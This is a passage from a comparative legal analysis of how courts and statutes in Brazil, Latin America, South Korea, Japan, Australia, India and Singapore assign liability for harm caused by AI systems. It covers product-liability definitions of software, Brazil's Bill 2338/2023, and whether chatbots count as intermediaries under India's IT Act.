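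It is debatable whether running an AI system is such an activity. In 2010 the STJ refused to apply the paragraph to Orkut, Google's former social network, holding that offensive messages from users were not a risk inherent in the business of hosting content. (The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platforms changed the liability rules for user content.) An AI company would cite the Orkut decision. The job applicant could answer that the software, not a user, produced her rejection.

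Much also depends on how the judge describes the activity. Rejecting thousands of job applicants without human review clearly puts their rights at risk, but the same activity could be described as using office software, which sounds harmless. Article 927 does not specify which description to use.

A São Paulo case shows how uncertain the law is. A professional announcer alleged that a shopping centre's shopkeepers' association had used his voice without permission in an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software. The trial judge dismissed the claim because AI had generated the voice. On 31 October 2024 the state's appeal court annulled that judgment and ordered an expert to compare the voices. Mulholland reports that the court reasoned that generative systems build on existing human expression, so using a commercial tool does not relieve a customer of its duty of care.

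The ruling did not decide that the association must pay. It is also a weak precedent for strict liability, because the court relied on a duty of care, a concept from fault-based liability. Mulholland adds that the announcer could hardly prove by ordinary means that his voice was in the training data. A close match between the two voices might still persuade a judge that someone had copied the announcer's, but the expert would have to rule out a coincidental likeness.

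### The liability chapter of the AI bill

Brazil's Congress has been trying to write a clearer rule for years. In 2021 the Chamber passed Bill 21/2020, which would have made fault-based liability the default for AI, taking into account whether a company had made reasonable efforts to follow international standards and good market practice. The Senate instead appointed a commission of jurists, whose draft became Bill (PL) 2338/2023. A Senate committee formally set aside the older bill in December 2024.

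The 2023 text took almost the opposite approach. Under Article 27, providers and deployers had to compensate victims in full, however autonomous the system was. They were strictly liable ("respondem objetivamente") for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For all other systems, the bill presumed fault and reversed the burden of proof. Consumer cases stayed under the Consumer Defence Code, so the new rule mattered most to people like the job applicant. Because recruitment was on the high-risk list, she would not have had to prove carelessness or persuade a judge that the activity was risky by nature.

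Under Article 27, defendants in high-risk cases were liable "na medida de sua participação no dano", in proportion to their part in the harm. Mulholland welcomes this as a recognition that many companies contribute to an AI system. But if the software company caused 70 percent of the harm and then went bankrupt, the applicant might have recovered only the employer's 30 percent. Consumers are better off in this respect because the Consumer Defence Code generally makes companies in the supply chain jointly liable for the full amount.

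The Senate passed a different liability chapter when it approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Under Article 35, liability in consumer cases remains subject to the Consumer Defence Code. Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special statutes. When choosing between fault and strict liability, the judge must consider how autonomous the system is, how much risk it carries and what kind of company or public body is involved.

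The job applicant therefore loses the guarantee of strict liability. She can still argue that using a high-risk system is a risky activity under Article 927, but the employer can dispute this, and the outcome is uncertain until the court rules. Consumers lose much less because they keep the strict liability in Articles 12 and 14 of the Consumer Defence Code.

Under Article 37, the judge "inverterá o ônus da prova" (shall reverse the burden of proof) if the victim is in a weak position to prove her case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome. This wording is mandatory, whereas Brazil's data protection law only says that a judge *may* reverse the burden. The reversal also extends to every requirement of liability, including causation. A job applicant who can show that the software rejected her, but not why, might therefore gain more from this clause than from strict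 liability. If the judge reverses the burden on fault as well, the employer must prove that it was careful, which amounts to presumed fault.

Mulholland considers Article 37 an incomplete advance because the bill does not define when proof becomes excessively burdensome. A claimant may need a technical expert to convince the judge that the software is too opaque for her to prove her case. Claimants who cannot afford an expert are therefore less likely to have the burden of proof reversed, although the clause exists largely to help them.

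The risk categories still matter in the Senate's version because the judge must consider the level of risk. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, lists the high-risk uses in the committee text that went to the Senate floor, which include recruitment, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and the ranking of emergency calls. Credit scoring, which the 2023 bill had also named, is not on the later list, so a rejected borrower would have to argue that her loan was an "essential" private service, a category the list does include.

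Other changes moved the text further from the jurists' design. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the official minutes of the committee vote, senators removed AI systems in internet applications from the high-risk list, partly out of concern for freedom of expression. They also made the preliminary risk assessment recommended rather than mandatory. If a company skips the assessment, a victim cannot use it as evidence that the company knew of a danger. The committee left the regulation of interactive AI for later study, which makes it harder to predict how a judge would classify an ordinary chatbot.

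### Harm during supervised tests

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets companies test new products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Article 38 of the bill keeps participants liable for harm they cause during such tests. Mulholland says this prevents a "zone of irresponsibility" in which companies could use innovation as an excuse.

For example, a lender might test a new scoring model on 2,000 real applicants in a sandbox, with the regulator's permission. If the model wrongly refuses 40 of them, those 40 can claim on the same legal basis as applicants outside the test. The permission would not defeat a strict liability claim, but in a fault case the lender could cite the regulator's supervision as evidence that it had acted carefully.

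The clause does not cover every experiment because the bill, as Zanatta and Rielli note, excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, provided the company respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. Someone injured in a private test could still sue under existing law, but might not benefit from the bill's rule on proof. The EU directive leaves a similar gap for unreleased products.

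### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The Chamber created a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member who drafts the text for a vote. The committee's work plan scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, followed by a report and a committee vote (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Data Privacy Brasil's report on those hearings (2025) records a proposal for a technology-neutrality clause with a safe harbour. At one hearing, a speaker presenting the work of Serpro, the state data-processing company, argued for greater responsibility for harm caused by high-risk systems (Câmara dos Deputados, hearing summary).

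Progress then slowed. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still being drafted and that the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported a further delay, until after the October elections. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), the bill was still before the Chamber on 5 November. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate. Much of the recent public debate has been about paying journalists and artists whose work AI companies use, so the liability chapter could change with little attention.

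### Objections to strict liability and the replies

Companies object that strict liability treats careful and careless developers alike. The Chamber's 2021 bill addressed this by making reasonable efforts relevant to liability. Companies that supply general-purpose models add that they cannot control every later use, so a rule tied to the risk of the final application could make them pay for a customer's choices.

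Some scholars also see a case for leaving the law as it is. Mulholland cites the civil lawyers Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argued in 2019 that new technology does not necessarily require new legal solutions, because judges can usually interpret existing rules in light of the legal system's values. The STJ's credit-scoring ruling supports their argument, since the court reached a workable rule without a statute on AI.

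Mulholland's main reply is that the jurists' scheme would have influenced companies before anyone was hurt. A developer facing strict liability for a high-risk system would have had good reason to assess the risks and document its decisions. This reply is strong for harms that testing can reveal, such as recruitment software that penalises career breaks. It is weaker for errors that no affordable test would find, because strict liability still compensates the victim but does little to prevent the harm.

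Both sides complain about uncertainty. A 2026 column in the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios warned that a bill meant to make the law predictable could make it less so. Mulholland makes the same criticism of Article 36, because judges would have to choose the liability rule case by case and might contradict one another. The company cannot price its insurance, and the victim cannot tell whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. A victim with a single claim is less able to absorb that uncertainty than a large company that can spread it across hundreds.

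Mulholland goes further, suggesting that the Senate's text serves business interests and fits the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The evidence for this is mixed. Zanatta and Rielli report that the rapporteur removed protections for workers after requests from the National Confederation of Industry, but they do not trace the liability chapter to a similar request. They also welcomed the committee's compromise and urged both houses to pass it without weakening it further. The rapporteur listed the Coalition for Digital Rights among the text's supporters, alongside the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP. Digital rights groups could tolerate this compromise, since consumers keep their strict liability claims. It mainly disadvantages victims whom consumer law does not cover, such as the job applicant.

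### Argentina: risky things and risky activities

Article 1757 of Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code imposes strict liability for harm caused by the risk or defect of a thing, or by activities that are risky because of their nature, the means used or the circumstances in which they are carried out. This is wider than the Brazilian provision, which refers only to the activity's nature. Triage by a nurse may not be a risky activity in itself, but a lawyer could argue that it becomes one when a clinic relies on opaque software and allows ninety seconds per patient.

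The article also prevents defendants from relying on official authorisation or compliance with techniques for preventing harm, two defences that AI companies would like to use. Under Article 1758, anyone who carries out, uses or profits from a risky activity is liable, which could include both the clinic and the software provider.

Software is hard to classify as a "thing" because Article 16 of the code limits that word to material goods. A hospital robot qualifies, and a lawyer can treat the program inside it as part of the machine. For a chatbot or a scoring model, the better argument is that operating it is a risky activity. Consumers can also rely on Article 40 of the consumer protection statute, which makes companies throughout the supply chain jointly liable for harm from risky or defective goods and services.

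In 2014, Argentina's Supreme Court rejected strict liability for search engines in a claim by María Belén Rodríguez, a model whose name and pictures appeared in search results linked to sexual websites. The court required proof that the company knew of the unlawful content and failed to act. The case arose under the previous civil code and concerned links to pages written by other people, so a court could distinguish it from one in which a company's own model generates a false accusation. Even so, it gives AI providers their best argument in Argentina that information services should be subject to a fault rule.

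### Colombia and Chile: similar codes, different results

Andrés Bello drafted Chile's Civil Code of 1855, and Colombia later adopted a code based on it. Article 2356 of the Colombian code and Article 2329 of the Chilean code both begin with the rule that a person must repair harm attributable to their malice or negligence. They then give examples, such as firing a gun carelessly or leaving a ditch uncovered.

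Colombia's Supreme Court has used those examples since 1938 to build a special rule for dangerous activities. The claimant must prove that the defendant carried out such an activity and that it harmed her. The defendant can then avoid liability only by proving an outside cause, such as an unforeseeable natural event, the act of a third party or the victim's own conduct. Proof of ordinary care is not enough. Judges have disagreed for years about whether to call this strict liability or a presumption of fault, but the choice makes little difference to the victim.

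The familiar examples are physical, such as driving, supplying electricity and using explosives. Self-driving cars and industrial robots fit easily. The argument for including other AI systems is that they can also create an unusual danger that the people exposed to it cannot control. This is convincing for software that doses medicine automatically, but much less so for a chatbot whose poor advice the user can ignore. Colombia's consumer statute also leaves a gap, because it defines a defective product as a movable or immovable good, and a company could argue that a purely digital service is neither.

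Chilean law generally requires fault. Some Chilean scholars read Article 2329 as presuming fault when an activity is especially dangerous, but strict liability depends on specific statutes, including those on nuclear energy and aviation. Even the main consumer provision on deficient goods and services, Article 23 of Law 19.496, refers to a supplier's negligence. A Chilean patient who followed a chatbot's advice to stop her medicine would therefore face much the same difficulty as a Chinese patient in her position.

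The AI bill that Chile's government sent to Congress in May 2024 sorts systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and relies mainly on prohibitions, duties for companies and fines. Those duties could also help people claim compensation, because Chilean courts can treat the breach of a legal duty as fault in itself. A patient who proves that a company skipped a mandatory safety measure need not prove separately that a reasonable company would have taken it, but she would still have to prove that the missing measure caused her injury. If the company complied with every duty and the chatbot still gave the dangerous advice, she would have to prove ordinary negligence.

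## Whether software counts as a product: South Korea, Japan, Australia and India

South Korea, Japan, Australia and India, unlike Chile, have statutes that make producers strictly liable for defective products. Someone harmed by AI can use these statutes only if the software is a "product" (Australian law uses the word "goods"), and legislators wrote most of the definitions with tangible objects in mind.

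If the triage software counts as a product, the patient has to prove that it was defective. Otherwise, she usually has to prove that somebody was careless, and evidence of careful testing may defeat her claim.

Whether software counts as a product can depend on how the clinic receives it. A manufacturer may build it into a machine, such as a kiosk, or a provider may sell it as a program that the clinic installs on its own computer. The model may also stay on the provider's servers, so that the nurse types symptoms into a web page and gets a ranking back. This last arrangement looks more like a service, because the clinic never has a copy of the model. Most chatbots reach their users this way, and the Hangzhou court classed the chatbot in its case as a service.

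### South Korea: movable things and triple damages

The law firm Shin & Kim explains that South Korea's Product Liability Act defines a product as an industrially manufactured or processed movable item, including one that is part of another movable item or a building. The kiosk clearly meets this definition, and a fault in its software counts as a fault in the kiosk.

A program sold alone is harder to classify. The Korean Civil Act counts electricity and other controllable natural forces as "things", so a lawyer can argue that stored software is a movable thing too. The Seoul Central District Court treated Microsoft's database software as a product in a 2006 ruling on the Slammer worm, which had disrupted internet access across South Korea in 2003. The claimants lost because the court found no defect. This is only a trial court's ruling, and it concerned software that customers ran on their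 own machines. A company that keeps its model on a remote server can argue that it supplied only answers, not a movable thing.

A manufacturer is liable for harm to life, body and property, but not for damage to the product itself, according to Legal 500, a legal directory. It can defend itself by proving that it never supplied the product, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology of the time, or that the defect arose because it followed the legal standards then in force. A fourth defence allows the maker of a component to blame the design or instructions of the company that used it. A model's developer might try this defence if the kiosk's manufacturer had adapted the model badly.

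However, a manufacturer loses every defence except that it did not supply the product if it knew or could have known of the defect after the sale and did not take suitable steps to prevent harm. This matters for AI because providers often receive logs and complaints long after they deliver a system. If twelve hospitals have reported missed heart attacks among women, the kiosk's manufacturer would struggle to rely on the state of scientific knowledge at the time of sale.

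In South Korea, a manufacturer that actually knew of a defect, did nothing and so caused death or serious injury may have to pay up to three times the victim's loss. Suppose the maker of a hospital lifting robot learns from its logs that the gripper slips, but leaves the robots in service to avoid an expensive recall. If the gripper then slips and a patient falls and breaks her hip, a court could award her up to KRW 300 million for a loss of KRW 100 million (about 70,000 dollars). The court considers, among other things, how long the company sold the product, how much it earned from it and what it did to repair the harm.

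A company might leave its logs unread to avoid that knowledge. This would make it harder for the patient to win triple damages, but the company would still lose most of its defences if it *could* have known. The more serious gap is that none of these rules apply to software that falls outside the definition of a product. If a provider knew its online triage tool missed heart attacks and kept selling it, the patient would have to bring an ordinary fault claim under the Civil Act. She would probably win, since knowing about a danger and failing to act is strong evidence of fault, but she could not get triple damages under the Product Liability Act.

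The latest amendment to the Act in the official translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2017) dates from April 2017. The Korean chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a guide written by practising lawyers, describes later bills that would further ease the claimant's burden of proof, which the Act's presumption of defect already lightens, and strengthen orders to produce documents. The bills would help the patient injured by a kiosk, but would not make an online model a product. Chambers reports that they had attracted little political attention and predicts strong opposition from business.

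### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026, with amendments that parliament approved shortly before (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The Act regulates AI systems whatever form they take, so the distinction between a kiosk and a web page matters much less.

The strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes certain systems used in healthcare, recruitment, lending and transport. A company that offers such a system must tell users in advance that the system uses AI. It must also manage the risks, have a plan for protecting users, arrange human supervision, keep records of its safety measures and be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible. Companies must label the output of generative AI, and developers of models trained with very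 large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

Fines are capped at KRW 30 million (about 20,000 dollars), and four more weeks of testing could easily cost a large company more than that. They apply to only three breaches: failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative when a foreign company needs one, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A provider that skips risk management for its triage tool therefore faces no fine unless it also ignores the science ministry's order to correct this. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

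The Act gives victims no separate claim for compensation. It states the principle that people affected by AI should be able to obtain a meaningful explanation. A patient could also cite a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness in a claim under the Civil Act. The grace period would not prevent this, because it suspends the fines but leaves the duties in force.

However, it may be unclear who had that duty. In August 2025 the technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported uncertainty about who counts as a "user" when a hospital adopts diagnostic software, because the developer, device manufacturer, hospital, doctors and patients are all involved. Proposed changes to the Act have dealt with other matters. A bill of 27 July 2026, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026), would change the disclosure duties for generative AI.

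### Japan: the blade in the bag and the warehouse robot

Japan's Product Liability Act also covers only manufactured or processed movables, and the government reads it more narrowly than the Seoul court read the Korean Act. In April 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which explains how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. The guidance states that software alone, including AI, is not a product, but that a machine containing software is. It acknowledges that courts may disagree.

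In one of METI's hypothetical cases, an inspection company uses AI to examine X-ray images of handbags for stray pieces of metal. Under set conditions, the AI detects about 98 percent of objects at least one millimetre in size, and people check any images where its result is uncertain. The process is more accurate than inspection by people alone and takes half the time. In its fourth year, the process misses a two-centimetre cutter blade behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

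The customer can claim from the bag's manufacturer under product liability, because a bag with a blade in it is a defective movable. She would need to prove negligence to claim from the inspection company. In METI's view, the company would not be negligent just because nobody had double-checked the image, provided it had designed its inspection process sensibly and kept checking that the AI still worked well. METI thinks the AI's developer is unlikely to be liable to her if the system met the standard of a reasonable human inspector and the terms of the developer's contract.

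The customer is in a good position here only because a bag is involved. When the same kind of error occurs in an online triage tool, there is no manufacturer of a movable item, so the patient has to prove negligence against anyone she sues.

METI divides such negligence cases by whether the AI assists a human decision or replaces it. When the AI assists, a court considers whether the person's final decision was careful, much as it would if there were no AI. METI considers it reasonable to replace a human decision when there is a real need to leave it to the AI and the whole process is at least as accurate and safe as a reasonable person's work. A business that uses AI this way has to set it up and run it carefully, but need not check every output.

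The developer or provider of an assisting system will seldom be liable if it explained the system's limits. METI supports this with a 2018 Fukushima District Court judgment about a driver who followed a navigation system into a narrow, overgrown lane and scratched the car. The court found the manufacturers not liable because the driver was in the best position to see whether the road was safe.

That reasoning suits a driver who can see the branches much better than it suits the triage nurse, who has ninety seconds and cannot see that the tool underrates women's symptoms. METI partly allows for this by accepting that, where a user cannot easily foresee a risk or correct the output, the developer or provider may have a duty to design the risk out as well as explain it. But METI's study group did not examine cases in which the developer, provider and business user are three separate companies,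 as in the triage example, or cases involving open-source AI.

When the software is inside a machine, the product liability rules do apply. METI's most detailed case concerns a 300-kilogram warehouse robot that carries loads at walking pace. A software bug makes the robot underestimate its stopping distance, and it hits a worker. METI thinks a court would very probably find a design defect. The employer would probably not be at fault, because it could hardly have planned for a failure of the robot's basic safety function.

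METI then considers a case in which the robot leaves the factory without the bug and a later update introduces it. Japanese law judges a defect as of the product's delivery, and METI's experts disagreed about how this rule applies to updates. Some thought the update counts only if the robot already had a flaw at delivery that made an update necessary. Others argued that if a manufacturer sells a robot on the understanding that it will keep updating the software, it in effect delivers the software anew with each update. The second view fits the way companies sell robots much better, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of delivering a movable. If a court took the first view, the injured worker would have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent in preparing the update.

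In a further variation, the robot has a language model that diagnoses faults and displays advice on a touchscreen. The robot's battery overheats and an alarm blocks charging. The model wrongly attributes the alarm to a faulty temperature sensor and recommends switching the safeguard off. A worker does so, and the battery sets fire to goods in the warehouse. METI considers that product liability can apply even if the model runs on a remote server, because the manufacturer supplies it as part of the robot and the advice appears on the robot's screen.

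By the same reasoning, a Japanese triage kiosk that sent symptoms to a remote model could be a defective product, while a web page connected to the same model could not. There seems little reason for patients' rights to depend on which one they used. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has been studying the EU's new directive, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), but Japan has not extended its own Act to software.

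The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, does not fill the gap either. It puts the national government in charge of coordinating AI policy, and companies are expected to cooperate. The government may investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance and advice to the companies involved. The Act has no fines and creates no claim for compensation.

### Australia: software as goods

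The Australian Consumer Law expressly includes computer software in its definition of goods. In 2016 the Federal Court confirmed that this covers programs supplied without a disc or box, in a case the consumer regulator brought against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. The triage program on the clinic's computer therefore counts as goods, and the manufacturer is strictly liable if a safety defect in it injures someone, even if that person did not buy the program.

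It is less certain that a model used online counts as goods. The court in *Valve* also held that some of what customers received with the games, such as data that a computer does not execute, might not be goods. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concludes from this that classifying a digital product may require a close analysis of each component, which is more than most consumers or businesses can manage. Goods and services are also mutually exclusive, so a court must classify a mixed transaction as one or the other. The Treasury thinks a security system that stores its footage online would most likely count as goods as a whole. A clinic that only types symptoms into a web page receives no comparable device, so the provider has a strong argument that the clinic is buying a service.

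The strict liability for safety defects covers only goods. Someone who buys a service has other rights, including guarantees that the supplier will use due care and skill and that the service will be fit for its purpose. These rights help the clinic more than the patient, who did not buy the tool. A business can use the guarantees for most purchases under 100,000 Australian dollars, so a shop that pays 1,000 dollars a month for a chatbot could claim from the supplier if the chatbot misled the shop's customers.

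The shop would already be liable to those customers, whether the chatbot is goods or a service, because Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in business even by someone who acted honestly and reasonably. Some businesses told the Treasury that this was harsh because AI systems are known to invent facts, but the Treasury saw no reason to change the rule. A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's false answer therefore has a fairly strong claim, but the law generally does not allow damages for personal injury caused by misleading conduct.

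The manufacturer of defective goods has much the same defences as in South Korea, and two of them are difficult to apply to AI. It can argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods, so it might not be liable for a harmful update to a smart fridge a year after the sale. The Treasury suggests that the test could instead be whether the defect existed when the manufacturer gave up control, which would resolve the question that divided METI's experts. The manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time of supply could not have revealed the defect. Some people feared that AI companies would use this defence whenever a model did something unpredictable. The Treasury replies that a company must show that *nobody* could have discovered the defect, not just that it did not foresee the output itself.

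The Treasury found the law well suited to AI overall and recommended only limited changes. It favoured adding a clearer reference to digital products to the definition of goods and adjusting the definition of a manufacturer to match. It rejected a separate legal category for digital products, partly because courts would then have to choose among three categories when a sale combines several elements. It also concluded that Australian consumers of AI have protection similar to, and sometimes better than, that of consumers in the EU, Britain and Singapore. This conclusion is convincing for someone who wants a refund for a faulty device, but less so for someone injured by an online model, because the EU directive treats software as a product, while under Australian law the injured person would have to argue about which category the model falls into.

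In October 2025 the Australian government said it would consult the states and territories on the clarifications and make them "when appropriate" (Australian Treasury, *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

### India: solid, liquid or gas

India has no AI statute, and its AI guidelines are not binding, so a victim has to rely on general law. The most promising route to strict liability is the product liability chapter of the Consumer Protection Act 2019, in force since July 2020. It lets a consumer claim from a product's manufacturer or seller, or from a "product service provider", meaning someone who provides a service relating to a product.

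The manufacturer is liable if the product has a manufacturing or design defect, departs from its specifications, fails to match an express warranty or lacks adequate instructions and warnings. Unlike the law in Japan, South Korea and Australia, the chapter has no defence for defects that science could not yet detect. The chapter covers injury, damage to other property and the distress that accompanies them, but excludes purely commercial or economic loss, so someone who lost her savings after following a chatbot's investment advice could not use it.

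India's definition of a product covers articles, goods or substances "in gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which includes a kiosk. For a program sold alone, a claimant could cite a 2004 ruling in which the Supreme Court treated standard software on discs as goods. But that case was about sales tax, and a program downloaded without a disc fits the statutory wording less well.

An online model fits even less well. The patient might argue that its supplier is a product service provider, but that term applies only if the service relates to a product. The argument could work against a company that maintains the software in a kiosk, but it would probably fail against one that offers only a chatbot.

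A consumer can still complain about a deficient service under the Act's ordinary rules, although complaints about professional services often become arguments about negligence. Those rules exclude services provided free of charge. An Indian who stopped taking heart medicine on the advice of a free chatbot could therefore lose at the outset, whereas a Brazilian could argue that the company earned money from the service indirectly. The triage patient is a consumer of the clinic's services, but the software provider could argue that she is not a consumer of the software, because the clinic bought it for its business.

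The Act's definition of "defect" is also difficult to apply to AI. A product is defective if it fails to meet a standard that the law or a contract requires, or that the seller has claimed for it. A claimant can point to a technical standard for a pressure cooker, but there may be no agreed rate of missed heart attacks that would make a triage model defective, particularly when the model changes with every update.

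Because of these problems, *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, by the lawyers Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, recommends that legislators include software and adaptive systems in the definitions of "product" and "defect". It also recommends making each company's responsibility depend on how much control it had over the system, and suggests that India consider a safe harbour for companies with a recognised certificate. Control is a sensible basis for dividing responsibility between a developer and a clinic. The safe harbour is riskier for victims, because a certified company could still sell a tool that fails women, and the patient might then recover nothing from the company.

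### Singapore: negligence and contract

Singapore has no general statute that makes producers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, so classifying software as a product would achieve much less there. The Australian Treasury illustrates the difference with an AI vacuum cleaner that fails to turn and damages furniture. An Australian buyer can demand a repair without identifying the fault, and may also recover the cost of the furniture. A buyer in Singapore may get a repair, a replacement or a lower price under consumer law if the machine did not work as advertised, but must bring a separate tort claim, usually for negligence, for the furniture.

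Singapore's main consumer statute generally limits claims to 30,000 Singapore dollars, about 23,000 US dollars. A contract may allow a larger claim, but the triage patient's contract is with the clinic. She would need to prove negligence to recover from the software provider, whether the clinic used a kiosk, a program or a web page.

The table shows whether strict product liability is likely to be available for each form of software.

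| Country | Built into a machine | Sold alone | Reached over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Disputed; one trial court treated such software as a product | Probably not |
| Japan | Yes; METI would include a remote model supplied as part of the machine | No, according to METI | No, unless it is part of a machine |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Uncertain; probably not if the customer receives only answers |
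| India | Probably | Unclear | Probably not, unless the service relates to a product |
| Singapore | No; negligence or contract | No; negligence or contract | No; negligence or contract |

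## When platforms and AI services lose legal immunity: India and Brazil

Product liability rarely helps people harmed by words or pictures. When a fake nude video or a false accusation spreads online, the victim often sues the company whose service carried it. That company may be protected by a safe harbour, which frees an online service from liability for what other people publish there, usually on condition that it removes unlawful material after proper notice. This defence can end the case before a judge considers any defect or carelessness.

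A social network that receives ten million posts a day cannot check each one before publishing it. If it were liable for every libel, it might let only trusted users post, or shut down. The safe harbour leaves liability with the author and makes the network liable only when it fails to remove a post that it has a duty to remove.

This assumes there is an author to sue. The schoolteacher in the example of China's notice rule has no author to sue, because the parent only asked a question and the chatbot wrote the accusation of theft. If the chatbot's provider were also immune, she could not recover damages from anyone.

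Many services are harder to classify because they carry other people's content and also generate their own. An AI search tool may quote a newspaper accurately and then add a false sentence. A social network may host a picture that its own image generator made. In January 2026 India's IT ministry warned X that it could lose its immunity over sexualised pictures of women that users had made with the chatbot Grok. X hosted those pictures like any other post, but a model belonging to the same group of companies had generated them.

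### Section 79 of India's IT Act

India's Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", meaning those who receive, store or transmit an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provide a service related to that record. The definition covers telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafés.

An intermediary is immune under section 79 only if it meets further conditions. Either it only provides access to a system that carries or hosts other people's information, or it does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the content. In both cases it must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's rules. It loses immunity if it helps or induces someone to break the law, or if it learns of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly. The Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) that only a court order or a government notice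 counts as learning of it, so under section 79 itself a platform need not act on a private complaint alone.

A company that loses its immunity does not automatically have to pay. The teacher would still have to prove defamation or another civil wrong, as she would against a newspaper.

A chatbot's provider would have trouble persuading a judge that it handles records on behalf of someone else. Even if it succeeded, its model selects every word of the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the condition against selecting or modifying content.

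### ChatGPT in the Calcutta High Court

The first significant Indian ruling on this question came in a lawsuit against OpenAI. IndiaMart, a large online marketplace for businesses, sued in December 2025 because ChatGPT left out links to its site. *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a note from the law firm JSA, explains that OpenAI withheld the links because IndiaMart was on a US government list of markets associated with intellectual property violations. Other marketplaces on the same list still appeared in ChatGPT's answers. IndiaMart argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and that India's IT Rules therefore prohibited it from discriminating.

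On 20 May 2026 Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show the links while the case continued. The judge distinguished a search engine, which works like a directory, from a language model, which generates new content in response to a question. On a first view, ChatGPT was therefore an "originator", the Act's term for someone who sends or generates an electronic message, or causes someone else to do so. But the judge called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, after expert evidence, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?*

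Being classified as an originator helped OpenAI, because originators do not have an intermediary's duties under the IT Rules. But originators also have no immunity under section 79, so in a defamation case OpenAI would have a reason to argue that it is not an originator.

The company could borrow an argument from Mohapatra (2026), in *Generative AI*, that the user is the originator and the company only provides the resource, because the model produces nothing until somebody writes a prompt. The statute gives this some support, because a user who types a prompt does "cause" a message to be generated. The argument is persuasive when a pupil tells the chatbot to write that his teacher is a thief, but much weaker for the parent who asked an innocent question, because the accusation was not in the prompt.

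Other Indian courts have dealt with AI output without settling who must compensate a victim. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against several companies, some of which offered tools that imitated his voice. The court reasoned that offering such a tool without a celebrity's permission itself violates the celebrity's rights, so it did not treat the user as the only wrongdoer. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court found in an interim ruling that OpenAI had not infringed the news agency ANI's copyright by training ChatGPT on its content, according to IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026). That ruling helps developers defend their training methods, but it would not help OpenAI against the teacher.

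### Labels, filters and deadlines

The government has meanwhile added to what an intermediary must do to stay immune. Its amendments to the IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio or visual material, created or altered by computer, that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. The amendments cover a cloned voice in which the teacher confesses to theft, but not a chatbot's written accusation, even though that could also get her fired.

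According to SCC Online (2026), an intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic material must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful content. It must block sexual images made without consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people, among other things. It must label the synthetic material it allows and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that identify the tool. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label synthetic material before publishing it. The rules exclude routine editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, if it does not distort the meaning.

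A platform has three hours to remove material after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, down from 36. It has two hours when someone complains about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a summary on a government information portal. Under the rules, a platform does not lose its immunity by removing material, even with automated tools. Without that clause, a platform might worry that filtering counted as selecting content.

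The rules have a weakness when applied to AI companies, because they cover intermediaries and their main penalty is the loss of immunity. If a court decides that an image generator is an originator, its provider can argue that the rules do not apply to it, and it would have no immunity to lose. The victim could then sue the provider without having to overcome section 79's immunity, but she might be unable to rely on the duties to filter and label.

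In July 2026, a member of India's Parliament asked the government whether chatbots are intermediaries. The minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the nature of the service and what it does (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026). That is probably legally correct, but it gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to launch a product.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

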